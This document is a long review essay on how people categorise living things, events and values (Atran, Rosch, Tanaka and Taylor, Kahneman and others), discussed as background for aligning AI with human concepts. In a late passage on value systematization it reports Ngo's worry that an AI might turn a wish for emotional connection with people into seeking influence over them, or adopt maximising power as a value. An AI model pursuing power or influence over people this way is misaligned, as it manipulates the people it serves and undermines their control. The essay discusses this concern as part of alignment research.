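The pattern did not hold for every life form. For trees, which they have cultivated in the forest for centuries, the Itzaj also distinguished between generic species and folk-specifics. For fish, their main break came above "fish" itself rather than above "catfish" or "sardine". Atran and colleagues think this is because the Itzaj believe that water spreads disease.

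The fish result points to a weakness in the method. The questions were supposed to be about facts nobody knew, but the Itzaj know a lot about disease. In a related experiment, one Itzaj woman thought that a disease of rats and mice would spread further than one shared by tapirs and squirrels. She explained that rats and mice live close together, whereas tapirs and squirrels probably caught theirs from something like a bat bite. If people reason this way, a break above the generic species may partly reflect what they know about how diseases spread. This is less of a problem for the Michigan participants, who knew little about the species and also answered questions about proteins and enzymes.

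### Could similarity explain the result?

Atran argues that perceived similarity can't explain how far people generalize a fact. If it could, Americans would extend facts about white oaks to all trees, because they find trees similar enough for "tree" to be basic on Rosch's measures. Instead, they hesitate to extend such facts beyond oaks, even though most of them can't tell a beech from an elm.

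Differences between the two environments don't explain the result either. Atran (2002), in *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding*, compared an inventory of trees in the Petén with a study of the Chicago area. In both places, 69% of tree genera had only one local species (158 of 229 in the Petén and 40 of 58 around Chicago). The gaps between kinds of tree are therefore about as easy to see near Chicago as in the rainforest, but the Americans hadn't learned to see them.

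Atran concludes that people everywhere assume that each generic species has an essence, a hidden nature that causes its typical appearance and behaviour. For example, we think of a three-legged albino tiger cub as striped and four-legged by nature. He believes this assumption is part of a mental faculty that evolved specifically for thinking about living things.

Some evidence for this comes from children. Medin and Atran describe a study in which Yukatek Maya children and adults in Mexico heard about a baby animal born to one species and raised by another, such as a cow's calf raised by pigs. All age groups expected it to grow up like its birth parent, even in unfamiliar traits such as the shape its heart takes during sleep. This suggests that young children already believe in something like an inherited nature. But the stories only involved generic species, so they can't show that people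 assign essences to that rank more than to others.

The argument against similarity also has a gap. The leading similarity model, published by Daniel Osherson and colleagues in 1990, requires a number for how alike the members of each group are. Atran and colleagues acknowledge in a note that, depending on those numbers, the model could fit a sharp drop above "oak" or above "tree", but they argue that one set of numbers can't produce both.

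That is true if there is only one kind of similarity. People might believe that oaks and maples look alike but differ a great deal inside, and use the first belief to recognise trees and the second to guess about their enzymes. The model does have a separate problem. It predicts that a fact about a closer group should support a stronger conclusion, which was mostly not the case. For example, the Itzaj were no more willing to draw conclusions about all mammals from agoutis (a kind of rodent) than from "large green agoutis".

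### What the names give away

Language offers a simpler explanation. "Red oak" contains the word "oak", so someone who has never seen an oak can tell that a red oak is a kind of oak, and may guess that it is much like other oaks. The word "oak" gives no similar clue that an oak is a tree. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, suggest that American students may have picked up their expectations from naming patterns like this one. The Itzaj could have the same expectations for a better reason, their knowledge of the plants and animals.

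The design of the experiment makes this hard to rule out. Atran and colleagues chose the Michigan groups mainly by the form of their names, with simple words for generic species and longer compounds for the ranks below. One sequence ran from "lark" through "meadow lark" to "northern meadow lark". A reviewer pointed out that meadowlarks are not larks. The researchers doubted that the students knew this, and they were probably right, but in that case the students had only the name as a reason to group the two together.

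Many Itzaj names also contain the name of the broader group, as "red oak" contains "oak". "Agouti" is *tzu'*, "green agouti" is *ya'ax tzu'*, and "large green agouti" adds another word in front. Both populations could therefore have relied on the names when making inferences. A better test would include names that break this pattern, such as "tabby" and "cat", to see whether people extend facts from tabbies to cats as readily as from red oaks to oaks.

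Atran replies that people can use a name to decide where to apply an expectation, but only if they already assume that things with the same simple name share hidden properties. This is a fair point, but the assumption need not be specific to biology. Coley and colleagues note that even two-year-olds expect things in the same category to share hidden properties, and that children can use labels to learn which things those are. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that people generalise only from the features they have noticed, but much weaker evidence for an innate faculty for living things.

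### Words that do not mean the same to everyone

*The Evolution of Inclusive Folk-Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning* (Hong, 2023) shows that agreement about names also depends on rank. Hong visited 23 ethnolinguistic groups in southwest China, as well as Mandarin speakers. In each community, 10 to 25 people looked at pictures of animals and said whether various local words, including the broadest one available, applied to each animal.

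Everyone agreed on the names of generic species, but in every community except the Mandarin speakers, people disagreed about what the broadest word covered. Among the Yi of one town in Sichuan, that word is *nibuhibu*. There, 42% of people applied it to every animal in the pictures, 33% to mammals and birds but not to the small creatures Hong calls "wugs" (worms, bugs, frogs and snakes), and 25% only to mammals. Nobody included wugs but left out birds, so people disagreed about whole life forms rather than individual species.

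Mandarin speakers all applied *dongwu* to every animal, but Japanese scholars adopted the word for "animal" only in the 1870s, when they translated Western science, and textbooks brought it to China a few decades later. As late as 1864, a translation of a book on international law used *dongwu* for "movable property". Hong argues that wide terms tend to lose their meaning unless institutions such as schools or churches maintain it, because people have few occasions in everyday life to learn exactly what such terms cover.

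Hong also compared two Lisu communities. Missionaries had invented a Lisu word for "animal" that literally means "all kinds of meat". In a strongly Christian county, 18 of 22 people recognised it, and 14 gave it the full meaning. In a much less religious town about 130 kilometres away, only 2 of 18 had heard of it.

This comparison is quite persuasive about how one word survives, but the statistical evidence for the wider theory is weaker. Hong found that people used their widest word more broadly where religion or education had influenced it, but only the Christian Lisu and the Mandarin speakers counted as influenced, so the result depends on two communities. Years of schooling made no detectable difference. Hong also relied on people who were easy to reach and used no pictures of plants.

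These findings are consistent with Atran, because people can have a concept without a word for it. Berlin had already noted that many languages have no name for the kingdoms, and he would also predict universal agreement about generic species. But the three meanings of *nibuhibu* within a single town matter for the mapping claim, since a translator would have to choose among them. If other broad terms vary in the same way, human words will be a more reliable guide to human concepts at the middle ranks than at the top.

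### Do people classify living things by their usefulness?

The value claim would gain support if people sorted plants and animals by what they could do with them, because the level they preferred would then be evidence of what they care about. The anthropologist Eugene Hunn argued in 1982 that usefulness strongly influences how people sort them. He studied the Tzeltal, a Maya people in Mexico, who take little interest in butterflies and moths but have detailed names for their larvae. Some of the larvae are good to eat and others damage crops.

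Berlin, who also worked with the Tzeltal, put more weight on what people can see. In one classroom demonstration, American students sorted museum skins of birds from the Peruvian Amazon. They had never seen the birds and had no use for them, but they produced the same groups as biologists and the local Huambisa and Aguaruna peoples.

Stringer objects in *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages* that the students could sort the birds only by how they looked, because a museum skin doesn't sing, eat or build a nest. The Kaluli of Papua New Guinea classify birds by appearance too, but they also have seven groups based on sound, including birds that whistle, birds that weep and birds that say their own names. The Kayapó of Brazil distinguish 56 kinds of bee, with names that may refer to how the bees fly, the shape of the nest or the quality of the honey.

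Berlin and his colleagues regarded classifications like these as "special-purpose" systems alongside one general-purpose taxonomy. Stringer accepts that the universal ranks exist but doubts that the special-purpose systems are less important, and calls the choice between universal and culture-specific classification a false dichotomy. English speakers also use both kinds of system when they talk about pets, crops and weeds.

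Atran's position is compatible with this. Atran claims only that no society classifies living things exclusively by whether they are useful or harmful, and agrees that cultural importance determines whether people subdivide a generic species. Hunn could accept both points. Usefulness clearly affects which creatures get names and how finely people divide them, but it explains less well why the same ranks appear among creatures that nobody uses.

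The same people can classify animals by use or by nature, depending on how a researcher words the question. Medin and Atran report that when they asked Itzaj to put "similar" animals together, people sorted them by use and didn't agree with one another. One might group horses with cows because both carry loads, while another might group tapirs with cows because people eat both at festivals. When the researchers asked which animals "go together by nature", the Itzaj produced a taxonomy much like those found elsewhere. The change of wording made no significant difference to how American students sorted the animals.

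When the Itzaj first saw horses in the sixteenth century, they classified them as a kind of tapir, and they still use the same word, *tzimin*, for both. Biologists also place the two animals in the same order, although one carries people and the other is wild game. This evidence doesn't depend on the researchers' questions, which a sceptic could say they kept changing until they got the taxonomy they expected.

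The taxonomy that cultures share is the one people give when a question steers them away from how they use the species. This agreement is therefore poor evidence about what they value, and groups that share a taxonomy can still value its species differently.

### Naming and induction in the same people

The Michigan participants reasoned mainly at the level of "oak", while Rosch's students in California treated "tree" as basic. This contrast could in principle come from a difference between the samples. Coley and colleagues also presumed, without testing this, that "oak" would be the basic level for the Itzaj on Rosch's tests.

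*Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004) compared the two kinds of task directly. Five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults listed the features of groups such as "plant", "tree", "oak" and "desert oak", and rated how strongly they would generalise to the same groups. For living things, the number of features tended to rise most at "tree", and the strength of inferences at "oak".

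Listing features and naming seem to follow the same pattern here, though they are not quite the same task. Atran and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which students could identify most local birds only as "bird". Medin and Atran's explanation is that people lose the ability to recognise generic species without practice but keep the habit of reasoning about them.

In a further experiment from 2004, adults said how alike they believed the members of each group were. For living things, these beliefs predicted their inferences, but the features they knew did not. This supports a similarity theory based on the similarity people assume rather than the similarity they have observed. It also suggests that category utility, when calculated from the features people can list, may find the level at which they name a tree but miss the level at which they reason about it.

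"The human level" of a concept is therefore ambiguous, at least for living things. Anyone looking for it in an AI's model would have to choose between "tree", the word people use, and "oak", the level at which they expect new facts to hold. The choice may matter less for artefacts. In the 2004 experiments, the preferred level varied more between artefacts, but the results of the two tasks matched more closely.

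## Does the basic level move with expertise, task and subject matter?

Dougherty proposed that people's basic level rises from "oak" to "tree" as they lose contact with nature. If so, learning about nature should lower it again. Rosch's original experiments hinted at this, since one participant, an airplane mechanic, gave quite different answers about airplanes from everyone else. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) followed this up in *Object Categories and Expertise* with people who had spent years studying dogs or birds.

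### Experts on dogs and birds

They ran three experiments, each with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, most of whom took part more than once. Nobody had much experience with both animals, so each group could serve as novices on the other group's subject.

In the first experiment, the experts listed features of "animal", "dog", "bird" and four kinds each of dog and bird, such as "beagle" and "robin". A feature counted as new only if the same person had not already listed it for a more general category. Outside their own field, people added many more new features for "bird" or "dog" than at the level below, but within their field they added almost as many at the lower level. Bird experts listed 5.1 new behaviours for the average kind of bird, compared with 4.2 for "bird" itself. Dog experts listed only 2.5 new behaviours for the average breed, and their extra knowledge of breeds was mostly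 about body parts, size and colour.

The experts then named pictures as quickly as they could. They used specific names for 57% of the pictures from their own field and 21% of those from the other field, even though nearly all of them knew the specific names in both. Within their own field, bird experts used specific names for 74% of the pictures, but dog experts for only 40%. Tanaka and Taylor point out that identifying species is almost the definition of birdwatching, while dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. The names people use therefore seem to depend on both what they do with the animals and how much they know.

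In the third experiment, people read a name, then saw a picture, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The table shows average response times, in milliseconds, when the name matched the picture.

| | Specific ("robin", "beagle") | Basic ("bird", "dog") | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
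| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

In their own field, experts were about as fast with specific names as with basic ones. The design made specific names easier, because people saw a list of the animals beforehand and the wrong specific names belonged to animals that looked quite different from the one pictured. But this was equally true for novices, so it doesn't explain why experts did better.

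The specific level came to match the basic level but did not clearly surpass it. Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis found a similar limit in 1997 in six experiments with songbird experts, where the original basic level remained privileged throughout.

The toy taxonomy helps to explain why specific categories catch up with basic-level ones more easily than they overtake them. Each "kind" stands for a category like "bird", and each "animal" for a species like the robin. If someone knows one feature of each group, six of each kind and one of each animal, category utility is 1.34 for a kind and 0.73 for an animal. Learning five more features of every animal raises the animal's score to 1.28, but it also raises the kind's to 1.81, because knowing the kind narrows down which animal it could be. An animal overtakes its kind only when *b* > 4*t* + 6*m*, where *b*, *t* and *m* are the numbers of features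 known for each animal, group and kind. Here, that means more than 40 features for each animal. Doubling the number of animals in each kind would double that requirement.

The formula doesn't explain everything. When someone knows as much about each animal as about each kind, it still predicts a clear advantage for the kind, but Tanaka and Taylor's experts were equally fast at both levels. People can also be faster at the specific level without any expertise. Murphy and Hiram Brownell found that people confirm that something is a penguin faster than that it is a bird, presumably because penguins look so unlike other birds.

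Tanaka and Taylor say that whether experts have a new basic level depends on the definition. If the basic level is whichever level people prefer, it has moved for the bird experts, at least in naming. If it is the most general level at which things have similar shapes and people handle them in similar ways, it has not moved, because dog experts still see that dogs share a similar shape. Tanaka and Taylor choose the second definition and conclude that expertise only makes the specific level more accessible.

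The definition of "basic level" matters a lot for value concepts. Fairness has no shape, so its basic level can only be the level people prefer to use, and that preference is what changes with expertise. Tanaka and Taylor also suspect that expertise is often very narrow. For example, someone who owns a collie might call collies "collies" and every other dog a "dog". If people learn most about the things they care about, their preferred level will tend to be more specific for those things.

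Some domains may also have no clear basic level. Proffitt (1997) reported in *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level* that no level of the biological categories met Rosch's criteria.

### Spotting the animal before the bird

The answer also depends on how quickly people have to respond. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, showed people photographs for 26 milliseconds each. Participants lifted a finger from a button if the picture contained a target, which was any animal in some blocks of trials and only birds (or only dogs) in others. They took about 390 milliseconds to respond to an animal, 434 to a bird and 452 to a dog. So they could tell that there was an animal before they could tell which kind it was, which is the reverse of the usual order.

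At least 90% of the false alarms in the bird and dog tasks came from other animals, so Macé and colleagues varied how many other animals people had to ignore while looking for dogs. With no other animals among the pictures, any sign of an animal was also a sign of a dog, and people took 391 milliseconds, about as long as for "animal". They took 459 milliseconds when half of the non-dog pictures showed other animals, and 478 when all of them did. Much of the delay therefore comes from how similar the alternatives are. Similarity may not explain all of it, because *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* reports that the more general level kept its advantage when the researchers controlled for similarity.

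Related evidence comes from people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. Rogers, Watling and colleagues (2005), in *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, tested nine patients. The patients were as good as healthy people at judging whether a picture matched a general name such as "animal", but the six most severe cases did worse with basic names such as "bird". Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, conclude that people can know something is an animal without first recognising it as a bird.

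Rogers and colleagues also produced the reversal in healthy people. Participants heard four regular beeps and had to answer on the last one. They were most accurate with "bird" when they had as long as they normally took, but more accurate with "animal" when they had to answer 400 milliseconds sooner.

Their explanation uses a neural network model in which similar things have similar patterns of activity. "Animal" applies to a wide range of patterns, so it starts to activate while a picture's pattern is still only roughly right. For the same reason, it survives damage that blurs the patterns. "Bird" starts later, but its activity rises faster because birds have similar patterns, and it usually reaches the threshold for an answer first.

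Macé and colleagues favour this model, but they also distinguish seeing from naming. Earlier studies that found a basic-level advantage all involved words to some degree, and people usually took more than 600 milliseconds to respond. By then they had seen enough detail to recognise a bird, and "bird" may have come to mind first simply because it is the usual word. This can't be the only cause of the reversal, since the participants who heard the beeps also read a word before every picture.

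Palmeri and Mack (2015), in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, identify another condition. In the very fast experiments, people answer the same question hundreds of times in a row, whereas in the older ones the questions switch between levels. When Mack and Palmeri varied picture duration and question repetition separately, the basic-level advantage disappeared only if the pictures were brief *and* the question stayed the same. People don't normally answer the same question hundreds of times in a row, so this result favours the basic level as the usual starting point in everyday life.

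One study suggests that the task people are doing changes how their brains represent what they see. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) measured electrical activity at the scalp while people looked at birds, other animals and vehicles. When the task was to find animals, the researchers could not tell from the signals whether someone was looking at a bird or another animal. When the task was to find birds, they could, from about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They could distinguish animals from vehicles in both tasks. If AI models work in a similar way, a translator built while a model was doing one task might miss a distinction that the model makes in another.

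People also seem to favour the basic level when they remember. Pansky and Koriat (2004), in *The Basic-Level Convergence Effect in Memory Distortions*, gave people stories containing either specific terms such as "sports car" or general ones such as "vehicle". In both cases, people tended to remember a basic-level term that had not been in the story. The shifts from specific and general terms were about equally strong, so memories were not simply becoming vaguer.

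The evidence on which level infants learn first is mixed. Medin and Waxman, in *Conceptual organization*, describe experiments with toys in which one-year-olds distinguished categories such as cats and horses whether or not they had heard a new word for the toys, but distinguished animals from vehicles only if they had heard one. But Macé and colleagues cite work by Jean Mandler in which children between 18 and 30 months had categories for animals and vehicles without clearly separating the basic categories within them.

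### Scenes, events, people and emotions

Most of this evidence is about animals and artefacts, but many of the things people value are not objects. The basic level would be hard to extend to them if, as Tversky and Hemenway argued, a level is basic because its members share parts. Chairs, for example, share a seat, a back and legs, which determine both a chair's shape and what people do with it. Tversky and Hemenway thought scenes and events could be divided into parts too, but it is less clear what the parts of fairness would be.

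Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, tested whether a basic level requires parts. He made coloured, roughly rectangular figures that differed in size, colour, edge and surface pattern but had almost no parts, and arranged them in a taxonomy so that most of the distinguishing features appeared at the middle level. That level had the structure of a basic level even though its members had no parts in common. A basic level therefore needs features that cluster, but these can be of any kind, and in principle an abstract concept could have them.

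There is some direct evidence of a basic level for events. Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, built nine taxonomies from participants' own answers and then asked people to list attributes at three levels. They listed significantly more attributes for the middle level than for the top one, but not significantly more for the bottom level than for the middle. This repeats the attribute test that Rosch used for furniture, but her test of overlaying objects' outlines has no equivalent for events. People can produce these taxonomies when asked, but that doesn't show that they normally think about events that way.

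The preferred level for events also varies between languages. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* finds that the basic-level verbs for eating and drinking in Maniq, a language of southern Thailand, are highly specific. Everyone eats, so a lack of experience can't explain why other languages use more general verbs.

Scenes have a plausible taxonomy, in which a pebbly beach is a kind of coast and a coast is a kind of natural scene. The order of recognition resembles the one for animals. Loschky and Larson (2010), in *The natural/man-made distinction*, found that people can tell a natural scene from a man-made one before they can tell what kind of natural or man-made scene it is. But places can also be parts of other places, as a kitchen is part of a home. Someone who values their home probably has in mind one particular place, with its rooms and its history, and we learn little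 about that from its position in a taxonomy of scenes.

Murphy cites work by Nancy Cantor and Walter Mischel that found a basic level among personality types. These types have no shape, so the shape tests can't apply. The taxonomy is also doubtful, because the same woman can be an extravert, a nurse and a mother, and none of these is a kind of any other. Tanaka and Taylor cite research suggesting that once people know someone well, they tend to stop thinking of that person as a member of a social category. Tanaka later found that people recognise a familiar face as an individual, such as Tom Cruise, as quickly as they recognise it as human. Here expertise is familiarity with a person, and it takes people below every category to the individual, as it did for the woman buying a chair for her father.

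Emotions form a somewhat more orderly hierarchy, since annoyance is a kind of anger and anger is a kind of emotion. But jealousy can involve anger, fear and love together, so it has no single place in that hierarchy. Tanaka and Taylor mention studies that extend the basic level to emotions and personality traits, and they regard this as an advantage of defining that level by preference. Their other definition requires things to have a shape, so it doesn't work for emotions or traits.

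Expertise may not affect abstract categories in the same way. Tanaka and Taylor discuss a 1984 study by Murphy and Jack Wright, in which experienced clinical psychologists had less distinct categories than child counsellors and undergraduates. The experts presumably knew more, but their knowledge made the categories overlap. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that abstract categories may have a different structure, or that experts organise them differently. If the same is true of concepts such as fairness, the people who have thought about them most may draw the least distinct boundaries around them.

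### One word, many concepts

People who prefer the same level and use the same word for it may still have different concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States about ten animals or ten politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not answering at random.

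The researchers then grouped people by their answers, using a statistical method that adds another group only when the data justify it. With about 100 people per concept, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two people had the same version ranged from about 14% to 70% across animals and from 13% to 33% across politicians.

A second experiment, in which another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers of versions. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They also agreed that Donald Trump is rich but disagreed about whether he is interesting, though Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply mean something different by "interesting". "Graceful" and "interesting" are partly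 evaluations, so in these examples people differ most on the kind of feature that matters most for studying their values.

Marti and colleagues report that two people agreed on average only 50% of the time, and as little as 33% for some concepts. When a large group answers a question with two options, average agreement between pairs of people can't fall much below 50%, however divided the group is, so these figures must measure something other than simple agreement. The paper's grouping of people doesn't depend on them.

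The study also didn't test which birds people call finches. Two people could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same birds in a garden, just as everyone in Hong's villages agreed on the names of generic species. A translator that only had to recognise finches might therefore suit everybody. But if it also had to judge how similar other animals are to finches, for instance to decide whether a rule about finches should cover a new creature, it would have to choose one version of the concept.

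People are also poor at noticing these differences. Marti and colleagues asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they had. For most questions they guessed about two-thirds, even when almost nobody agreed with them. Someone who explained a value concept to an AI would probably make the same mistake and not think to ask whether other people meant something else by the word.

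## At what level do people value things?

The evidence so far concerns how people name, recognise and reason about things, not how much they care about them. If the concepts people ultimately care about cluster at a middle level, we should see at least two effects. First, when asked what matters to them, people should mostly name things like their children, friends, home or garden, and seldom "living things" or "a high level of serotonin". Second, their preferences should change less when one middle-level description replaces another than when the new description is at a different level. A woman who wants to save the oaks at the end of her road may start to feel differently about them if someone calls them "vegetation" or "forty tonnes of cellulose and water".

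Economists usually assume that describing something differently doesn't change how people value it, because a preference is about the state of the world. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue instead that people value mental representations, which is why someone can feel differently about the same packaged meat when the label changes from "5% fat" to "95% fat-free".

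Asking about a more general category first can greatly change the value people state. Kahneman and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which people said they would pay $85 to protect the coast of Alaska from oil spills. Other people first said what they would pay for environmental programmes in general, then divided that sum among more specific causes. Their answers implied that protecting the Alaskan coast was worth 29 cents. People who heard only about Alaska probably didn't think of the other causes they might support, so the drop may have more to do with attention than with levels. But if a stated value can fall by a factor of almost 300 when the question starts at a more general level, we can't assume that preferences are stable at any level. A proper test of the second prediction would describe the same thing at several levels and find where people's answers change least.

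### Birds in an oil pond

Some of the best evidence for a middle level comes from contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as the survival of a rare species. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected the government to use this method to calculate damages, so the company hired economists to test it. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta. The questionnaire described migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil, and asked what people would pay to have the ponds covered. Its three versions differed only in the number of deaths this would prevent each year.

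| Deaths prevented | Average payment | Median payment | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

People offered about the same amount to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000. The researchers left out 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or gave a zero that looked like a protest. The remaining answers varied so much that the study could easily have missed a modest increase. The true average might have been almost 50% higher for 200,000 birds, but not close to a hundred times higher. Having ever hunted waterfowl seemed to matter more than the number of birds. In the researchers' main model, people who had were willing to pay $42 to $112 more than people who hadn't.

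Kahneman and colleagues explain this result as valuation by prototype. Someone who reads the question probably imagines a single exhausted bird, soaked in black oil and unable to escape. Their feelings about that image determine how much they offer, and the number of birds hardly affects the amount. Other surveys found similar results. People in Toronto offered almost as much to clean up the polluted lakes in one region of Ontario as to clean up every polluted lake in the province. People in four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one.

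Defenders of contingent valuation replied that the bird survey was badly designed and that many other surveys find that people will pay more for a larger amount of a good. The question remains unsettled. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their basic analysis gave ambiguous results on whether people would pay more to prevent larger spills.

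Kahneman and colleagues accept that people respond to numbers when they see several to compare. In one experiment, people read that a species had declined by a certain percentage and decided how much of a $40 contribution should go to restoring it. The appeal of the species and the size of the decline both affected the amount, but their effects were additive. If people had been estimating how much value was at stake, a larger decline should have raised the allocation more for a species they loved than for one they didn't care about.

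Even if people do value birds through a typical image, that wouldn't show that they value things at the basic level, although "bird" was the basic level for Rosch's students. The researchers chose the words, and if they had written about mallards, people would presumably have imagined a mallard. The image also contains much more than the concept "bird", since the oil and the struggle to escape are what upset people. Kahneman and colleagues also point out that people can form a prototype of almost anything on the spot, such as a typical day of a seaside holiday, which has no obvious level in a taxonomy.

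There may still be an upper limit. A single image can represent a set of similar things, but not a very mixed set. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people value a mixed set at little more than its most valuable member. They say this may explain a survey about pollution in Los Angeles harbour, in which people offered more to help the peregrine falcon, the bald eagle and two kinds of fish than to help the fish alone. People may simply have cared about the birds. Rosch found that the average of two outlines was recognisable if both came from the same basic-level category, but usually not if they came from different ones. If valuation by prototype needs a recognisable typical member, it should work up to the basic level and start to fail above it. This is the best argument in this research for the value claim, though it combines two sets of findings that nobody collected for that purpose.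 It also sets no lower limit, because "mallard" brings up an image at least as clear as "bird" does.

Categories can also affect values by providing a standard of comparison. People call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small because they compare the eagle with other birds and the car with other cars. Kahneman and colleagues asked people how much moral satisfaction they would get from helping with two problems: damage to coral reefs, and a rise in a type of bone marrow cancer among the elderly. Among people who had not seen the other problem, the reefs scored higher, at 3.54 against 2.84. Among people who had, the cancer scored higher, at 4.18 against 3.24. The researchers explain that people who had seen only one problem compared the reefs with other ecological problems, among which they seem serious, or the cancer with other health problems, among which it seems minor. If so, the categories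 that affected people's values were "ecological problem" and "health problem", which are far more general than "bird".

### Abstract values

The values that psychologists study are usually much more abstract than basic-level concepts like "bird". Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory has ten basic values, including security, tradition, benevolence, achievement and power. They form a circle in which neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict, so people who care a lot about benevolence tend to care less about power. Researchers have found roughly this structure in dozens of countries.

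That is impressive evidence of regularity across cultures, at a level far more abstract than "child" or "home". But Schwartz defined values as goals that apply across many situations, and people taking the standard surveys rate items written by researchers, so a father who cares most about his daughter has no way to say so. The surveys can show how abstract values relate to one another, but not that people would choose to express what they care about in such abstract terms.

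People also associate the same abstract value with different behaviour. Paul Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for concrete examples of various values. The typical examples differed between the countries, and people within each country differed a lot too. Yet students could usually match an example from another country to the right value, so they seemed to share an understanding of the abstract values.

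A talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, makes a similar point about honesty. Before speaking, one honest person may check whether they can fully endorse the words. Another may worry listeners will take the words to mean something stronger than intended, and a third may want rigorous evidence for every statement. The speaker counts these as three different values. Someone who sincerely says that a medicine works, without having looked at any studies, might satisfy the first person but not the third. All three would say they value honesty, but the word is a poor guide to what each of them would do.

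The preferred level may also depend on how far away something is. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. For example, someone might think of moving house as "starting a new life" a year ahead, and as "packing boxes" the day before. Related experiments found that people's abstract values were more closely connected with their plans for the distant future than with those for the near future. So even if we knew the level at which someone values something today, they might think about it at another level when they have to act.

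### What people tell a chatbot

Conversations with AI systems also provide evidence, without the problem of fixed lists. *Values in the Wild*, a 2025 study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 308,210 conversations with Claude models in which the answer required interpretation and not just facts. The researchers used Claude to identify the values that users expressed, and found 2,483 different ones. The ten most common were all abstract qualities, led by authenticity (3.8% of conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%).

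Much of the abstraction in Huang and colleagues' results came from their method, so the results support the view that people value things at an abstract level less strongly than they seem to. Huang and colleagues wanted short labels that they could count. To protect privacy, they recorded only values that users stated explicitly, left out private information, and removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This process would have excluded "my daughter Ana", however often Ana's mother talked about her.

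In the researchers' own example, a user planning a family reunion says they want everyone to come and the reunion to strengthen their family bonds. The researchers would record this as "family bonds". That is a fair summary, but it leaves out that the user was talking about one particular family and probably doesn't want to strengthen family bonds in general.

Also, people often use a chatbot to write or edit something, so someone who asks for clarity may only want a clearer email. In 54.9% of the conversations, Claude identified no human value. Huang and colleagues were mainly interested in the values that Claude expressed, and short labels make sense for that purpose. Their study is useful evidence about which abstract values people mention to a chatbot, but not about whether people's values are abstract.

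### Values that change level

The level at which people value things may change over their lives. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how someone can come to see their existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person with many separate worries about damage to nature may become an environmentalist. Utilitarians go further and replace many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. Ngo sees this as a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, much as scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.

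Values can also become more specific, a process Ngo calls value concretization. In one of his examples, someone who cares about friendship in general gradually comes to care mainly about a few particular friends. He also notes that the urge to systematise is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere, since people rarely try to derive their tastes in food from a general principle. These examples are plausible illustrations rather than data, but they suggest that the level at which people value things depends on the person and the subject.

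A person can adopt a broader value without giving up a narrower one. A man who loves two friends may support policies that help everyone in their country, partly because those policies help his friends. He might describe his aim as helping everyone, although he would still put those two first. To find out whether the broader value had replaced the narrower one, we would need to see what he did when they conflicted.

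Ngo suggests that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has. For example, it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. This could explain why people would value things at the basic level. If they already have basic-level concepts, values stated in those terms will be simple for them to hold. But Ngo doesn't think simplicity always favours the basic level. He expects that even a superintelligent AI would have concepts at many levels, and that "maximising power" might be a simple value for it. He worries that an AI that starts out wanting emotional connections with people might systematise this into wanting influence over them.

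### Attributes and rewards

Perhaps people value only some properties of apples or houses, rather than the objects themselves. The economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that people want goods for their characteristics. A meal, for example, provides nutrition, looks and taste, in proportions that vary from meal to meal. This view fits the woman who chose her father's chair by its height and armrests.

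Some evidence from neuroscience supports this. Shinsuke Suzuki, Logan Cross and John O'Doherty scanned people's brains while they decided how much they would pay for various foods. People's own estimates of how much fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins a food contained predicted how much they valued it. Patterns of activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, reflected these nutrients and the food's overall value, while patterns in a neighbouring part reflected only the overall value. This suggests that the brain works out a food's value at least partly from its estimated nutrients.

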